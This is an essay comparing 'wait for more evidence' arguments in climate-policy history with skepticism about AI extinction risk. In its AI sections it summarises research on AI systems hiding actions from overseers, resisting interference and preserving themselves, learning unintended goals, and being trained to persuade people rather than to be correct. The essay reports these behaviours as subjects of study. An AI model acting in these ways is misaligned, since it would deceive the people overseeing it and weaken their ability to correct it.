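# Uncertainty as a reason for delay in climate skepticism and in AI risk skepticism

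## What does it mean to say "wait for more evidence"?

People who say "wait for more evidence" argue that governments should put off costly action against a danger because the danger is uncertain and better evidence will come. In 1990 Robert Jastrow, who taught earth sciences at Dartmouth College, urged a five-year delay in policy decisions on carbon emissions. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Questions Raised About Global Warming and Its Causes* (1990), he argued that the delay would do little further harm and that scientists would very likely make significant progress in three to five years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2024 post in which Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of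 ordinary computer systems.

Jastrow was talking about global warming, and Casado about artificial intelligence, which some researchers fear could escape human control and kill everyone. Their arguments have the same structure but may not be equally good, because whether waiting makes sense depends on facts about the danger, and climate change and AI are very different dangers.

### The two dangers

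The Earth takes in energy from the sun and gives off heat to space. *Uncertainty In Climate Change Policy Analysis* (Jacoby and Prinn, 1994) compares it to an electric room heater, which, if it draws 600 watts, gets hotter until it gives off 600 watts. Greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide, methane and water vapour send some of the outgoing heat back down. When people add to these gases, mostly by burning coal, oil and gas, more heat reaches the surface than leaves it, and the surface warms until the flow out to space matches the flow in again. Sunlight supplies about 340 watts per square metre, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds roughly 4. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from such a doubling. Scientists understood the mechanism long before they could estimate climate sensitivity with any precision.

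Greenhouse gases accumulate while countries wait, because several of them stay in the air for decades to centuries. Stopping emissions later does not restore the earlier atmosphere. The ocean can absorb about 1,000 times as much heat as the atmosphere, and it slows warming at the surface. The warming measured at any given time is therefore less than the gases already in the air will eventually cause.

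AI extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans, has no comparable physics behind it. The usual explanation of how it could happen involves loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three things. The systems would have to be capable enough, including being able to hide what they are doing from their overseers, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to stop them. They would have to be inclined to use those capabilities against human wishes. And people would have to deploy them somewhere with enough access to do damage, such as a cloud computing platform or an energy grid.

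A system can have such a propensity even if nobody wanted it to, because developers train AI models instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a model will learn. A model whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions is "misaligned". Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather than to the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers any more correct.

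The worry about more capable AI systems rests on a theoretical argument, which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. The argument is that a sufficiently goal-directed agent will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because those things help with almost any goal. In the worst version, humans end up in the way of the system's goal and have no means left to stop it.

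Some experts think losing control of AI systems could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others find the whole scenario implausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Such judgements go out of date quickly, because the length of task that AI agents could complete on their own had, by the same account, doubled about every seven months since 2019.

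### Three claims that sound alike

People who oppose action against an uncertain danger may be making any of three claims, and they often move between them without noticing.

One is denial, the claim that the danger is not real. *Big oil companies united to fight regulations* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) recounts that in the 1990s an industry group called the Global Climate Coalition sent journalists a video suggesting that more carbon dioxide would help crops grow and could end world hunger. The equivalent for AI is the view that AI systems will never become capable enough to be dangerous, or that monitoring will always catch them in time. Calling a view denial need not imply bad faith, since the person who holds it may have good reasons and may be right.

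The argument for waiting allows that the danger may be real. In a booklet on climate, Mobil (1997) granted that there was "potential reason for concern" but said there was not yet enough reliable information to justify drastic action.

To dismiss a danger as speculative is to claim that the case for it is of too weak a kind to count as a reason for policy at all. The best-known example about AI is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They argue that estimates of extinction risk are guesses because they have neither a relevant track record nor a sound theory behind them. They ask the reader to imagine them announcing an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. A government could ignore that announcement without first proving that no aliens were coming or promising to look into the matter again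 in five years.

Lee Raymond, the chief executive of Exxon, combined denial with an argument for waiting in a 1997 speech. According to Climate Files' *1997 Exxon’s Lee Raymond Speech at World Petroleum Congress*, he asked whether the Earth was really warming, called the case for it far from airtight, and then asked for an open debate on the science before anyone chose a policy. Jacoby and Prinn had already described this reasoning, in which people move from uncertainty about the effects to doubt that the phenomenon is real, and then decide to do nothing costly until they see something happen. But someone who denies the problem claims to know something, while someone who argues for waiting claims not to know enough. A speaker who is sure that warming is harmless needs no further research before rejecting a carbon tax, and one who thinks the science is too weak to support a tax has little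 basis for being sure that warming is harmless.

The confusion also makes replies less effective. Proof that the planet is warming rebuts denial, but it does little to answer the complaint in Mobil's booklet that nobody knew enough about the problem to justify drastic measures.

### The argument for waiting in four premises

Laid out in full, the argument for waiting has four premises:

1. The harm is uncertain.
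2. Action now is costly.
3. Waiting will bring better evidence.
4. Action will still work when the evidence comes.

Therefore governments should put off acting until the evidence comes.

A homeowner who finds a crack in a wall and puts off an expensive repair while a surveyor measures the crack for six months is relying on all four premises. If the repair costs almost nothing, she may as well go ahead with it. If the measurements can't distinguish a harmless crack from a dangerous one, she gains nothing by waiting for them. If the wall may collapse in three months, the results will come too late to use. The argument for waiting therefore fails if any one of the last three premises is false. She may still have another reason to leave the wall alone, perhaps that cracks like this one are nearly always harmless, but that is a reason not to repair it at all rather than a reason to wait for the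 measurements.

Uncertainty gets most of the attention in public arguments for delay, but by itself it supports them the least. Mobil's newspaper advertisement before the 1997 Kyoto climate talks, which the Los Angeles Times quotes, called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action" that could throw economies into turmoil. That sentence covers uncertainty and cost, and the reader has to supply the rest of the argument. Uncertainty is also compatible with acting. President Bush (2001), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, listed what scientists did not know about warming, including how much the climate would change and how fast, and then said that the country could begin at once to address the causes. Jacoby and Prinn make the more basic point that an uncertain estimate has an upper limit as well as a lower one. The harm may therefore turn out much larger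 than expected, as well as smaller.

Thin evidence is also different from a low probability. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI behaviour relevant to loss of control and rate the overall evidence "weakly plausible". They say that this label grades the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is.

The premise about cost has to hold for each measure separately. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI systems from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register large models with the government or report serious incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do. They think it is a reason to introduce registration and reporting sooner, since such rules usually cost far less and would produce the missing information. The main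 purpose of these evidence-seeking measures is to find out how large a risk is, so "we don't know enough yet" is an odd objection to them. In the climate debate, Lempert and Hammitt (1993) made a similar point in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*. They thought that research on cleaner technology, institutional reform and technical aid to poorer countries mattered more in the near term than fixed emission targets. This amounts to doing a good deal while postponing the expensive step.

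Whether waiting will bring better evidence depends partly on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes observed harms as well as predictions and analysis grounded in technical methods and historical experience. A stricter reader might accept only observed harms. That standard is defensible for many risks, because the first injuries are limited and regulators can learn from them, but it cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the evidence. Anyone who argues for waiting on AI extinction risk therefore has to expect some lesser evidence to arrive first, perhaps from experiments or a smaller accident.

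Jacoby and Prinn connect the last two premises. They argue that waiting would be prudent if the uncertainty were going to shrink soon and greenhouse gases would build up only a little in the meantime. If the uncertainty was likely to persist while the gases accumulated, each further delay would add to the risk of future damage. The case for waiting therefore depends on how fast we learn compared with how fast the harm builds, and even a long wait can be safe if the harm builds slowly enough. Raymond addressed this comparison in the same 1997 speech when he said it was highly unlikely that enacting policies then, rather than 20 years later, would affect temperatures in the middle of the next century. Whether or not it was true, this was the right kind of claim for an advocate of waiting to make. Later sections test each premise for climate change and for AI.

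Dismissing the risk as speculative does not depend on the third or fourth premise. If the case for AI extinction is too weak in kind to count, it does not count today, whatever researchers may learn by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that better-founded forecasts are possible in theory but do not expect them soon, and their conclusion does not require them. Pointing out that extinction is irreversible does not answer the argument, because irreversibility matters only if governments should weigh the danger at all. A critic has to attack the standard itself and ask why a forecast needs a track record or an accepted theory before it can count for anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is partly political. They argue that a state restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject. They favour AI policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible,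 and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

### False alarm, missed danger and the burden of proof

A government facing an uncertain danger can raise a false alarm, taking costly action against something that turns out to be small or absent, or it can miss a danger that turns out to be real. *Global Warming*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, focuses on false alarms. It argues that if policymakers had acted on the forecasts of two years earlier, the country would have been left with expensive policies against a crisis that newer work had shown to be half as serious. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem in AI the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but they may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

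Acting unnecessarily and waiting too long can both be hard to undo. Jacoby and Prinn stress how long greenhouse gases stay in the air, but they also point out that money spent on cutting emissions isn't invested elsewhere, which leaves people permanently poorer. A needless halt to AI development would likewise lose some progress in medicine and science. The damage is unequal, though, especially if one mistake leads to extinction, because no one would be left to correct it. The evidence threshold for a measure, meaning how probable a harm must be to justify it, depends on how bad each mistake would be.

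A government that demands stronger proof before it acts will raise fewer false alarms but miss more dangers. With a fixed body of evidence, it can make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often. New evidence can reduce both, which is why waiting is attractive. But until that evidence arrives, a government that waits risks missing a danger.

The evidence may also settle nothing, and then the outcome depends on which side bears the burden of proof. One rule requires those who warn of a danger to prove it before anyone acts, while the opposite rule has governments act until someone shows that there is no danger. The economist Thomas Schelling rejected both in Project Syndicate's *Uncertainty and Action on Climate Change*. He wrote that the likelihood of the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsing this century looked small but was uncertain, and that there were choices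 other than waiting for full certainty or acting as though disaster were certain. Narayanan and Kapoor openly place the burden on advocates of restriction, who they say must defend high estimates of AI risk because those estimates are used to justify restricting people's freedom.

The burden of proof can also shift without anyone arguing that it should. Jastrow put a date on his proposal, so in 1995 his listeners could have asked whether the promised progress had come. Casado sets no date for his condition that governments first understand the marginal risks. Unless someone says what would count as understanding them, those who warn about AI carry the burden for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

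## How did climate-policy skeptics use uncertainty as a reason to wait?

The first people to advise waiting to act on climate change were mostly scientists who took the danger seriously. In *Energy and Climate* (1977), a National Academies panel led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle concluded that carbon dioxide's effects on the climate might be the main limit on fossil fuel use over the next few centuries. The panel thought this should lead "neither to panic nor to complacency" and called above all for research.

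Scientists with the same knowledge disagreed about whether it was enough to guide policy. The CO2 Newsletter, a small periodical of the time, quoted the climatologist Stephen Schneider's 1976 account of a respected meteorologist who modelled the climate himself but often objected when anyone used his estimates to influence policy. The meteorologist thought climatic theory was too weak to say much with certainty about the effects of more carbon dioxide, but Schneider thought it was good enough. Another issue of the newsletter reported that a rapidly growing number of scientists would base energy policy on what they already knew, while others wanted much more concrete evidence first. Its writer was heartened that there was so little polarization.

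### The Charney report

In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could rely on forecasts of warming. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, gathered eight colleagues in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days that July. They considered only how well anyone could predict the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule. Their report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), is usually called the Charney report.

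Carbon dioxide had risen from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979. The more realistic computer models predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the surface by 2 to 3.5°C. Charney's group put this warming, known as climate sensitivity, at about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The group also looked for effects that might cancel the warming and found none that could make it negligible. More low cloud could reduce it, but apparently by less than the extra water vapour in warmer air would increase it. So scientists in 1979 could not say whether a doubling meant 1.5°C or 4.5°C of warming, or what would happen in any particular region, but they already had good reason to think the warming would be well above zero.

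Charney's group also suspected that the deeper ocean took up much more heat than previously thought, which could delay the full warming by several decades. Researchers had generally assumed that heat mixed quickly into the top 70 metres or so and only very slowly below that, so the air would reach its new temperature within about a decade. A delay of several decades would mean that people might get no clear warning until the air held enough carbon dioxide to make a substantial change inevitable.

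Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in his foreword, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." Writers sometimes credit this sentence to Charney's group, which recommended no policy. The fourth premise of the argument for waiting is that action will still work when the evidence comes. Suomi's warning is a strong objection to waiting until thermometers show the warming, because that premise may be false by then. It is a weaker objection to waiting for better models or ocean measurements, which could arrive sooner.

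### What there was to wait for in 1980

In 1979, Washington was debating whether to increase carbon dioxide emissions, and hardly anyone was proposing to cut them. President Carter wanted to spend $88 billion on making liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release even more carbon dioxide than the fuels the country already burned. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), the source for much of this history, shows that uncertainty was a reason for caution about both cutting emissions and increasing them.

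The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald led a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advised the government mainly on defence. The group expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 2 to 3°C and the poles by 10°C, but concluded that the uncertainties were still too great for "far-reaching actions" against the warming. MacDonald also wrote to the president of the Academy that the country should try to understand the long-term consequences of synthetic fuel before spending heavily on it. He was consistent in wanting the government to hold off on both, since large emission cuts and large plants for turning coal into oil would each have committed the country to great expense while the climate was still poorly understood.

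In April 1980 President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, read a draft report on carbon dioxide from another White House office and complained that it was a disservice to alarm the public about hazards "so speculative and uncertain" in the middle of an energy crisis. His complaint came close to dismissing the danger as speculative, and he served a Democratic administration whose energy plan was at stake. Two months later Congress passed a law that created the synthetic fuel programme and ordered a study of the programme's effects on the climate.

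In the same spring the economist Thomas Schelling, who chaired a small Academy panel on the social effects of warming, summed up the case for waiting: "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." He was claiming that evidence would come and that it would come in time, the two premises that public arguments for delay most often omit. The panel also included Revelle and George Woodwell, an ecologist who had already attacked the synthetic fuel programme.

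### *Changing Climate* and the dispute over its chairman

The National Academy of Sciences published *Changing Climate*, the study that Congress had ordered, in 1983. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee. The committee asked for more research, including work on alternative fuels, and suggested that gases other than carbon dioxide might be an easier place to start. It did not recommend burning less coal or oil in the near term. Nierenberg summed up the message as "concern, but not panic".

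Most of the chapters gave reasons to think there was time. The economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe expected carbon dioxide to reach 600 parts per million around 2070, whereas extending the usual growth rate gave about 2035. Revelle forecast that sea level would rise about 70 centimetres over the next century, less than earlier estimates, and a workshop he ran concluded that the West Antarctic ice sheet was very unlikely to disappear in under 200 years. The modeller Joseph Smagorinsky, writing for the National Research Council, found no reason to dispute Charney's range for climate sensitivity.

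A group under Gunter Weller then looked for the warming in the temperature record and could not yet confirm that carbon dioxide was causing it. The group also used the record to estimate climate sensitivity. If the air before industry held close to 300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, sensitivity could be as high as 4.5°C. If it held much less, carbon dioxide had already risen a lot with little warming, and sensitivity should be below about 3°C. The committee adopted the lower half of Charney's range as more probable. The inference holds only if nothing else was affecting temperature, and scientists later found that particles from burning fuel had masked some of the warming by cooling the planet.

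Nordhaus and Yohe also argued that prudent policy generally could not rest on "best-guess" figures alone, because it should weigh the whole range of outcomes and the likelihood of each.

Twenty-five years later, in *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of playing down the problem. They argued that scientists had been moving towards agreement on limiting carbon dioxide, but that Nierenberg, in writing the report's synthesis, followed the economists over the physical scientists and took the most reassuring view wherever there was doubt. They thought he believed people would adapt easily, and suggested that his conservative politics had played a part.

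Nierenberg and colleagues replied using the committee's minutes and letters. The first author is the chairman's son, so the documents should be checked, but that is no reason to ignore them. They point out that another member of the project, Jesse Ausubel, drafted the synthesis, and that Nierenberg took charge of the original panel a year before Ronald Reagan's election. Congress had asked for a study of economic effects. The preference for a lower climate sensitivity came from Weller's group. In 2007 the committee's executive secretary, John Perry, wrote to Oreskes that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection.

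The reply's best evidence is its comparison of *Changing Climate* with other reports of the period. Two days before the Academy published its report, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued much more frightening forecasts of more than 5°C of warming by 2100. EPA staff calculated that a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would reduce the warming from 5°C to 3.5°C, but they judged the ban impossible. Since even they recommended only research and adaptation, it is hard to argue that Nierenberg suppressed a consensus for cutting emissions.

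The historians have better evidence for their claims about the tone of *Changing Climate* and how it was used. One reviewer, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it", although he also wanted the committee to promote nuclear power. Another reviewer thought the draft should have done more to calm people down. The archive lacks the exact draft the reviewers saw, so nobody can trace how their comments changed the text. Reagan's officials later cited the report as proof that the EPA had exaggerated.

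Whoever is right about Nierenberg, the case for delay that all the committee's members shared had a weakness. Charney's group had shown that past emissions had already committed the world to warming that would take several decades to appear. Schelling's comparison of how fast people learn with how fast the problem grows makes waiting look safe if it leaves out that warming and counts only what people can already measure.

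### A five-year delay falls due

In 1984 Nierenberg, Robert Jastrow and the physicist Frederick Seitz founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that first supported Reagan's missile defence programme. They turned to climate in 1989 with *Global Warming: What Does the Science Tell Us?*, arguing that much of the past century's warming had come before 1940, when emissions were still low, and that changes in the sun explained it better than carbon dioxide did. In 1990 Jastrow proposed a five-year delay.

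The skeptics had some grounds for asking to wait. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, reported that the warming so far roughly matched model predictions but was also small enough to be natural. It did not expect to be able to tell which for a decade or more. But the IPCC was confident that holding carbon dioxide at its current level would take an immediate cut in emissions of more than 60%. Each year of delay therefore added to a stock of gas that nobody knew how to remove. Shell (1988) had made both points in a company report, finding no need for immediate remedies but warning that once warming was detectable it "could be too late" to stop it.

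In 1995, the IPCC's second assessment found that the balance of evidence pointed to "a discernible human influence" on the climate. This was the kind of significant progress that Jastrow had predicted in three to five years. Someone who had sincerely asked to wait five years could then have said that the case for cutting emissions was stronger, or explained in some detail why the new evidence fell short.

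In a 1996 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting its peer review, because scientists had edited the key chapter after a meeting of government delegates. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, answered that he had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, as the IPCC's rules required. The industry-backed Global Climate Coalition made the same accusation as Seitz and called the edits "scientific cleansing".

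The coalition drew its members from oil, coal, car and power companies. Its background papers for politicians and reporters in the early 1990s described the role of greenhouse gases as poorly understood. Some members' scientists were telling them otherwise, which bears on the members' honesty more than on the argument. Those arguing for delay no longer set a date for ending it. In 1990 the coalition asked for more research before binding limits. It was still asking after 1995, and it never said what result would satisfy it.

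### The answer governments gave in 1992

By then almost every government had formally rejected uncertainty as a sufficient reason for delay. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which they adopted at the Earth Summit in June 1992, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Article 3.3 of the UN climate convention, opened for signature at the same summit, applies nearly the same words to climate change, with "should" in place of "shall". It adds that climate measures should secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost. The United States ratified the convention that October.

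People on both sides have read more into these sentences than they contain. The sentences rule out only the step from "we are not fully certain" to "so we should put this off". They don't specify how likely the damage has to be, who decides whether a threat is serious, or which measures a government should take. They also leave the premise about cost intact, so an opponent of a particular carbon tax could accept all of Article 3.3 and still argue that the tax was not cost-effective. Nordhaus and Schelling, who cared about the cost of each measure, would have had little trouble accepting the article.

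Mobil's 1997 advertisement is harder to reconcile with it, because Mobil gave "too uncertain" as a reason for having no plan of action, and governments had ruled out almost exactly that reasoning five years earlier.

### President Bush's letter and Frank Luntz's memo

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for rich countries. Before the final negotiations, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. On March 13, 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to Senator Chuck Hagel and three colleagues that he opposed Kyoto for both reasons, neither of which concerns scientific uncertainty.

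The letter's second decision, and the one for which Bush cited uncertainty, was to withdraw his campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. He cited an Energy Department prediction that limits would push power companies from coal to gas and raise electricity prices. This mattered all the more, he wrote, given "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about the causes of climate change and its solutions, and the lack of affordable ways to capture carbon dioxide. So the letter rests mainly on cost, and incomplete knowledge makes the cost seem less worth paying. This argument is structured more reasonably than Mobil's, but Bush did not argue that waiting would bring the missing knowledge in time.

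His description of the science was also out of date. In January 2001 the IPCC had judged that most of the warming of the past 50 years was likely due to greenhouse gases. The White House asked the National Academy of Sciences for a second opinion, and in June an Academy committee broadly agreed, while stressing how much remained uncertain about future warming. Bush drew on the committee's report in a speech that month, in which he listed the unknowns and then said the country could begin to act. In 2002 he announced a voluntary programme to slow the growth of emissions at first and stop it later "as the science justifies", but he did not say what finding would justify stopping it.

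While Bush was deciding his policy, the pollster Frank Luntz was advising Republicans on how to talk about it. In a 2002 memo, *The Environment: A Cleaner, Safer, Healthier America*, he warned that voters would change their views on global warming if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised politicians to make the lack of scientific certainty "a primary issue in the debate". He added that the scientific debate was closing against them, but that they still had time to challenge the science.

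Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, lists Luntz's memo among the leaked planning documents in which people describe controversy as a tool for managing the public. People who want to wait for evidence hope that the uncertainty will shrink, but Luntz advised his clients to make the most of it before it did. The memo does not show that every politician who mentioned uncertainty after 2002 was insincere, since many had probably never read it. In 2019, Luntz told a group of senators that he had been wrong about climate change and asked people to stop using the memo.

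### How a demand for certainty works

People who demand proof before regulation can block a rule even when they lose the scientific argument. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008) explain why in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*. Scientific findings are probabilistic, and scientists can refute a hypothesis but can never finally prove one. If an agency may regulate only when the evidence is unambiguous, opponents can therefore defeat most regulations or postpone them, often for decades, and the profitable activity can continue without their having to show that it is safe.

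In *SCAMming environmental policy*, Freudenburg uses two American decisions from December 2004 to show how much depends on the burden of proof. On December 21, a federal task force could not be sure that prescription drugs from Canada were safe, and it recommended that importing them stay illegal. The next day, the Forest Service could not be sure that logging would harm the environment, and it dropped requirements to study the effects and protect species. Freudenburg argues that most studies end in "maybe", so the outcome often depends on what an agency does when it doesn't know. An industry therefore doesn't need to control the agency if it can get "maybe" treated as "no".

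The two decisions show that uncertainty alone cannot explain either one. They don't prove bad faith, because agencies work under different laws, and a society may sensibly be stricter about medicines than about timber.

Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson reexamined controversies that other researchers had already documented, and concluded that the tactic was more common than scholars had recognized. Ceccarelli reports that in several of these cases skilled political actors hid an existing consensus, and that the tactic could work even after leading scientific bodies had spoken clearly. The researchers call their study exploratory. Because its cases were already famous as controversies, they can show that the tactic exists and how it operates, but not what share of all demands for more evidence is tactical.

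Ceccarelli argues that the public goes along with this tactic partly because journalists, courts and legislatures expect to hear two sides. Scientists who refuse to debate a contrarian look dogmatic, but if they agree, they give the impression that experts are evenly split. She borrows the term "epistemological filibuster" for the use of this tactic to delay policy. One of her examples is Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa withheld HIV drugs because of supposed uncertainty about the cause of AIDS. Before he became president, he had argued that patients should get even unproven drugs because it was unethical to wait for certainty. When speakers change their standard of proof to suit their interests, that is good evidence that they are using uncertainty as a tactic, and people can check for it without leaked memos.

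### Telling early advocates of delay from later ones

The date of an argument for delay matters because the evidence changed. In 1980 nobody had detected human-caused warming, cheap alternatives to coal hardly existed, and MacDonald and Schelling could argue for delay without leaving out anything important. By 2001 the IPCC had attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, and anyone who made the same argument had to ignore two decades of research that the early advocates of delay had asked for.

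The date of an argument for waiting is not enough to judge it by. Press called the hazards speculative in 1980, when it suited his administration, while Robert Lempert and James Hammitt argued in 1993 for putting off fixed emission targets and had a serious programme for the meantime. How people treated new evidence is more revealing. Schelling had expected knowledge to advance faster than the problem, and he later rejected waiting for full certainty. Seitz responded to the 1995 findings by alleging fraud. The early advocates of waiting also tended to want the research done whatever it might show. Nierenberg, for example, spent much of 1981 lobbying for money to finish his committee's study.

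None of this makes the honest version correct. Sincere people can overestimate how fast they will learn, and Schelling's panel probably did.

### What replaced the argument

As the evidence accumulated, opponents of climate policy came to rely less on uncertainty. *Discourses of Climate Delay* (2020), by William Lamb and colleagues, describes twelve arguments that accept climate change but still justify doing little about it. Some shift responsibility, for instance by pointing to China's larger emissions. Others stress the costs of action to poor households, promote cleaner fossil fuels, or hold that it is already too late. The paper classifies these arguments but doesn't measure how common each one is. Lamb and colleagues also acknowledge that many of them contain legitimate concerns. A carbon tax can hurt poor households, for example, and a politician who raises this to design a better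 tax is not delaying action.

Most of the twelve drop the first premise of the argument for waiting, that the harm is uncertain, and rely on the second, that action is costly. Faith in future technology is the most similar to the old argument, but its proponents would wait for a cheap solution rather than better evidence. It therefore needs its own version of the fourth premise, that the technology will arrive before the damage is done.

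In the United States, a court ruling also limited the use of the old argument. The EPA had declined in 2003 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because of scientific uncertainty. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that this reason was insufficient. The agency could decline on scientific grounds only if the uncertainty was so profound that it could not make a reasoned judgment. In 2009 the EPA issued its endangerment finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and became the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

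The second Trump administration set out to repeal the endangerment finding. In July 2025 the Energy Department published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, by five researchers known for doubting mainstream climate science: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. They accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argue that many models exaggerate the warming, that the economic damage is probably smaller than most people believe, and that American emission cuts would have an undetectably small effect on the global climate. The EPA cited the review when it proposed the repeal on the same day.

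The review uses gaps in the evidence to argue that the harm is modest. Unlike Schelling, it does not argue that governments should wait for further results. More than 85 climate scientists responded that the review was selective and often misrepresented the research it cited. In September 2025 a National Academies committee concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. The Academies had advised against hasty action in 1983, but now described the harm from greenhouse gases as beyond scientific dispute.

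By the time the EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it had largely dropped the scientific case. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not give it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. It added that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate, which is close to the arguments about other people's emissions in Lamb's list. Health and environmental groups sued within days. Unlike the argument for waiting, the legal argument does not weaken as the evidence improves. If the courts accept it, the EPA could not restore the limits in response to new evidence about the climate unless Congress changed the law.

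## Why do AI risk skeptics say extinction is too speculative to act on?

Climate scientists and their critics argued about climate sensitivity, which both sides could try to measure. The nearest equivalent for AI extinction risk is "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. In late summer 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economics writer Tim Harford joked that anyone who finds the question too tangled can always make up a number.

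Most of the skeptics discussed here share that suspicion. Some conclude that governments should ignore the danger, some that it needs more study before anyone takes drastic action, and some that it doesn't exist.

### Where a probability can come from

Narayanan and Kapoor made the most careful case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to people making such forecasts as research or companies using them privately. They argue that a forecaster could try to convince a skeptic by appealing to similar past events, to a theory that both accept, or to the forecaster's own good judgement. They think all three fail for AI extinction.

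Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often comparable drivers have crashed. Choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%, a difference they can accept. The choice matters more in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries leaving treaties or forced changes of currency. People have estimated the risk from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or whether people would lose control of it.

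They admit that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct comparison group. Governments plan for dangers with almost no precedent. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and nobody can work out from it how likely the next nuclear exchange is, yet few people call nuclear war too speculative for policy. But everyone agrees that nuclear weapons exist and work, whereas people still dispute whether AI could ever do what the extinction scenarios require.

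Theory can sometimes make up for missing precedents. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. Together these give a probability that a skeptic can check. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it matches what a human brain uses, at least roughly. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far less reliable than those behind the asteroid estimates, and even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

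That leaves judgement as the basis for estimating the risk. The Cosmos Institute explains in *Not Even Wrong* that every p(doom) measures how strongly someone believes doom will happen, given what they know, and the only formal requirement is that the person's beliefs are consistent with one another. But when an investment strategist tells CNBC that there is a 50/50 chance of AI destroying humanity by mid-century, viewers understandably take it for a fact about the world. In a long forecasting tournament in 2022, the more worried AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times those of the least worried professional forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave and found hardly any quantitative models and a lot of speculation. One suggestion, for example, was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

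### Whether a track record would help

People often trust forecasters who can't explain their judgements but have usually been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for rare events. They compare two hypothetical forecasters answering questions about events whose true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every risk smaller than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many questions it would take for the first forecaster to be 95% likely to have the better score.

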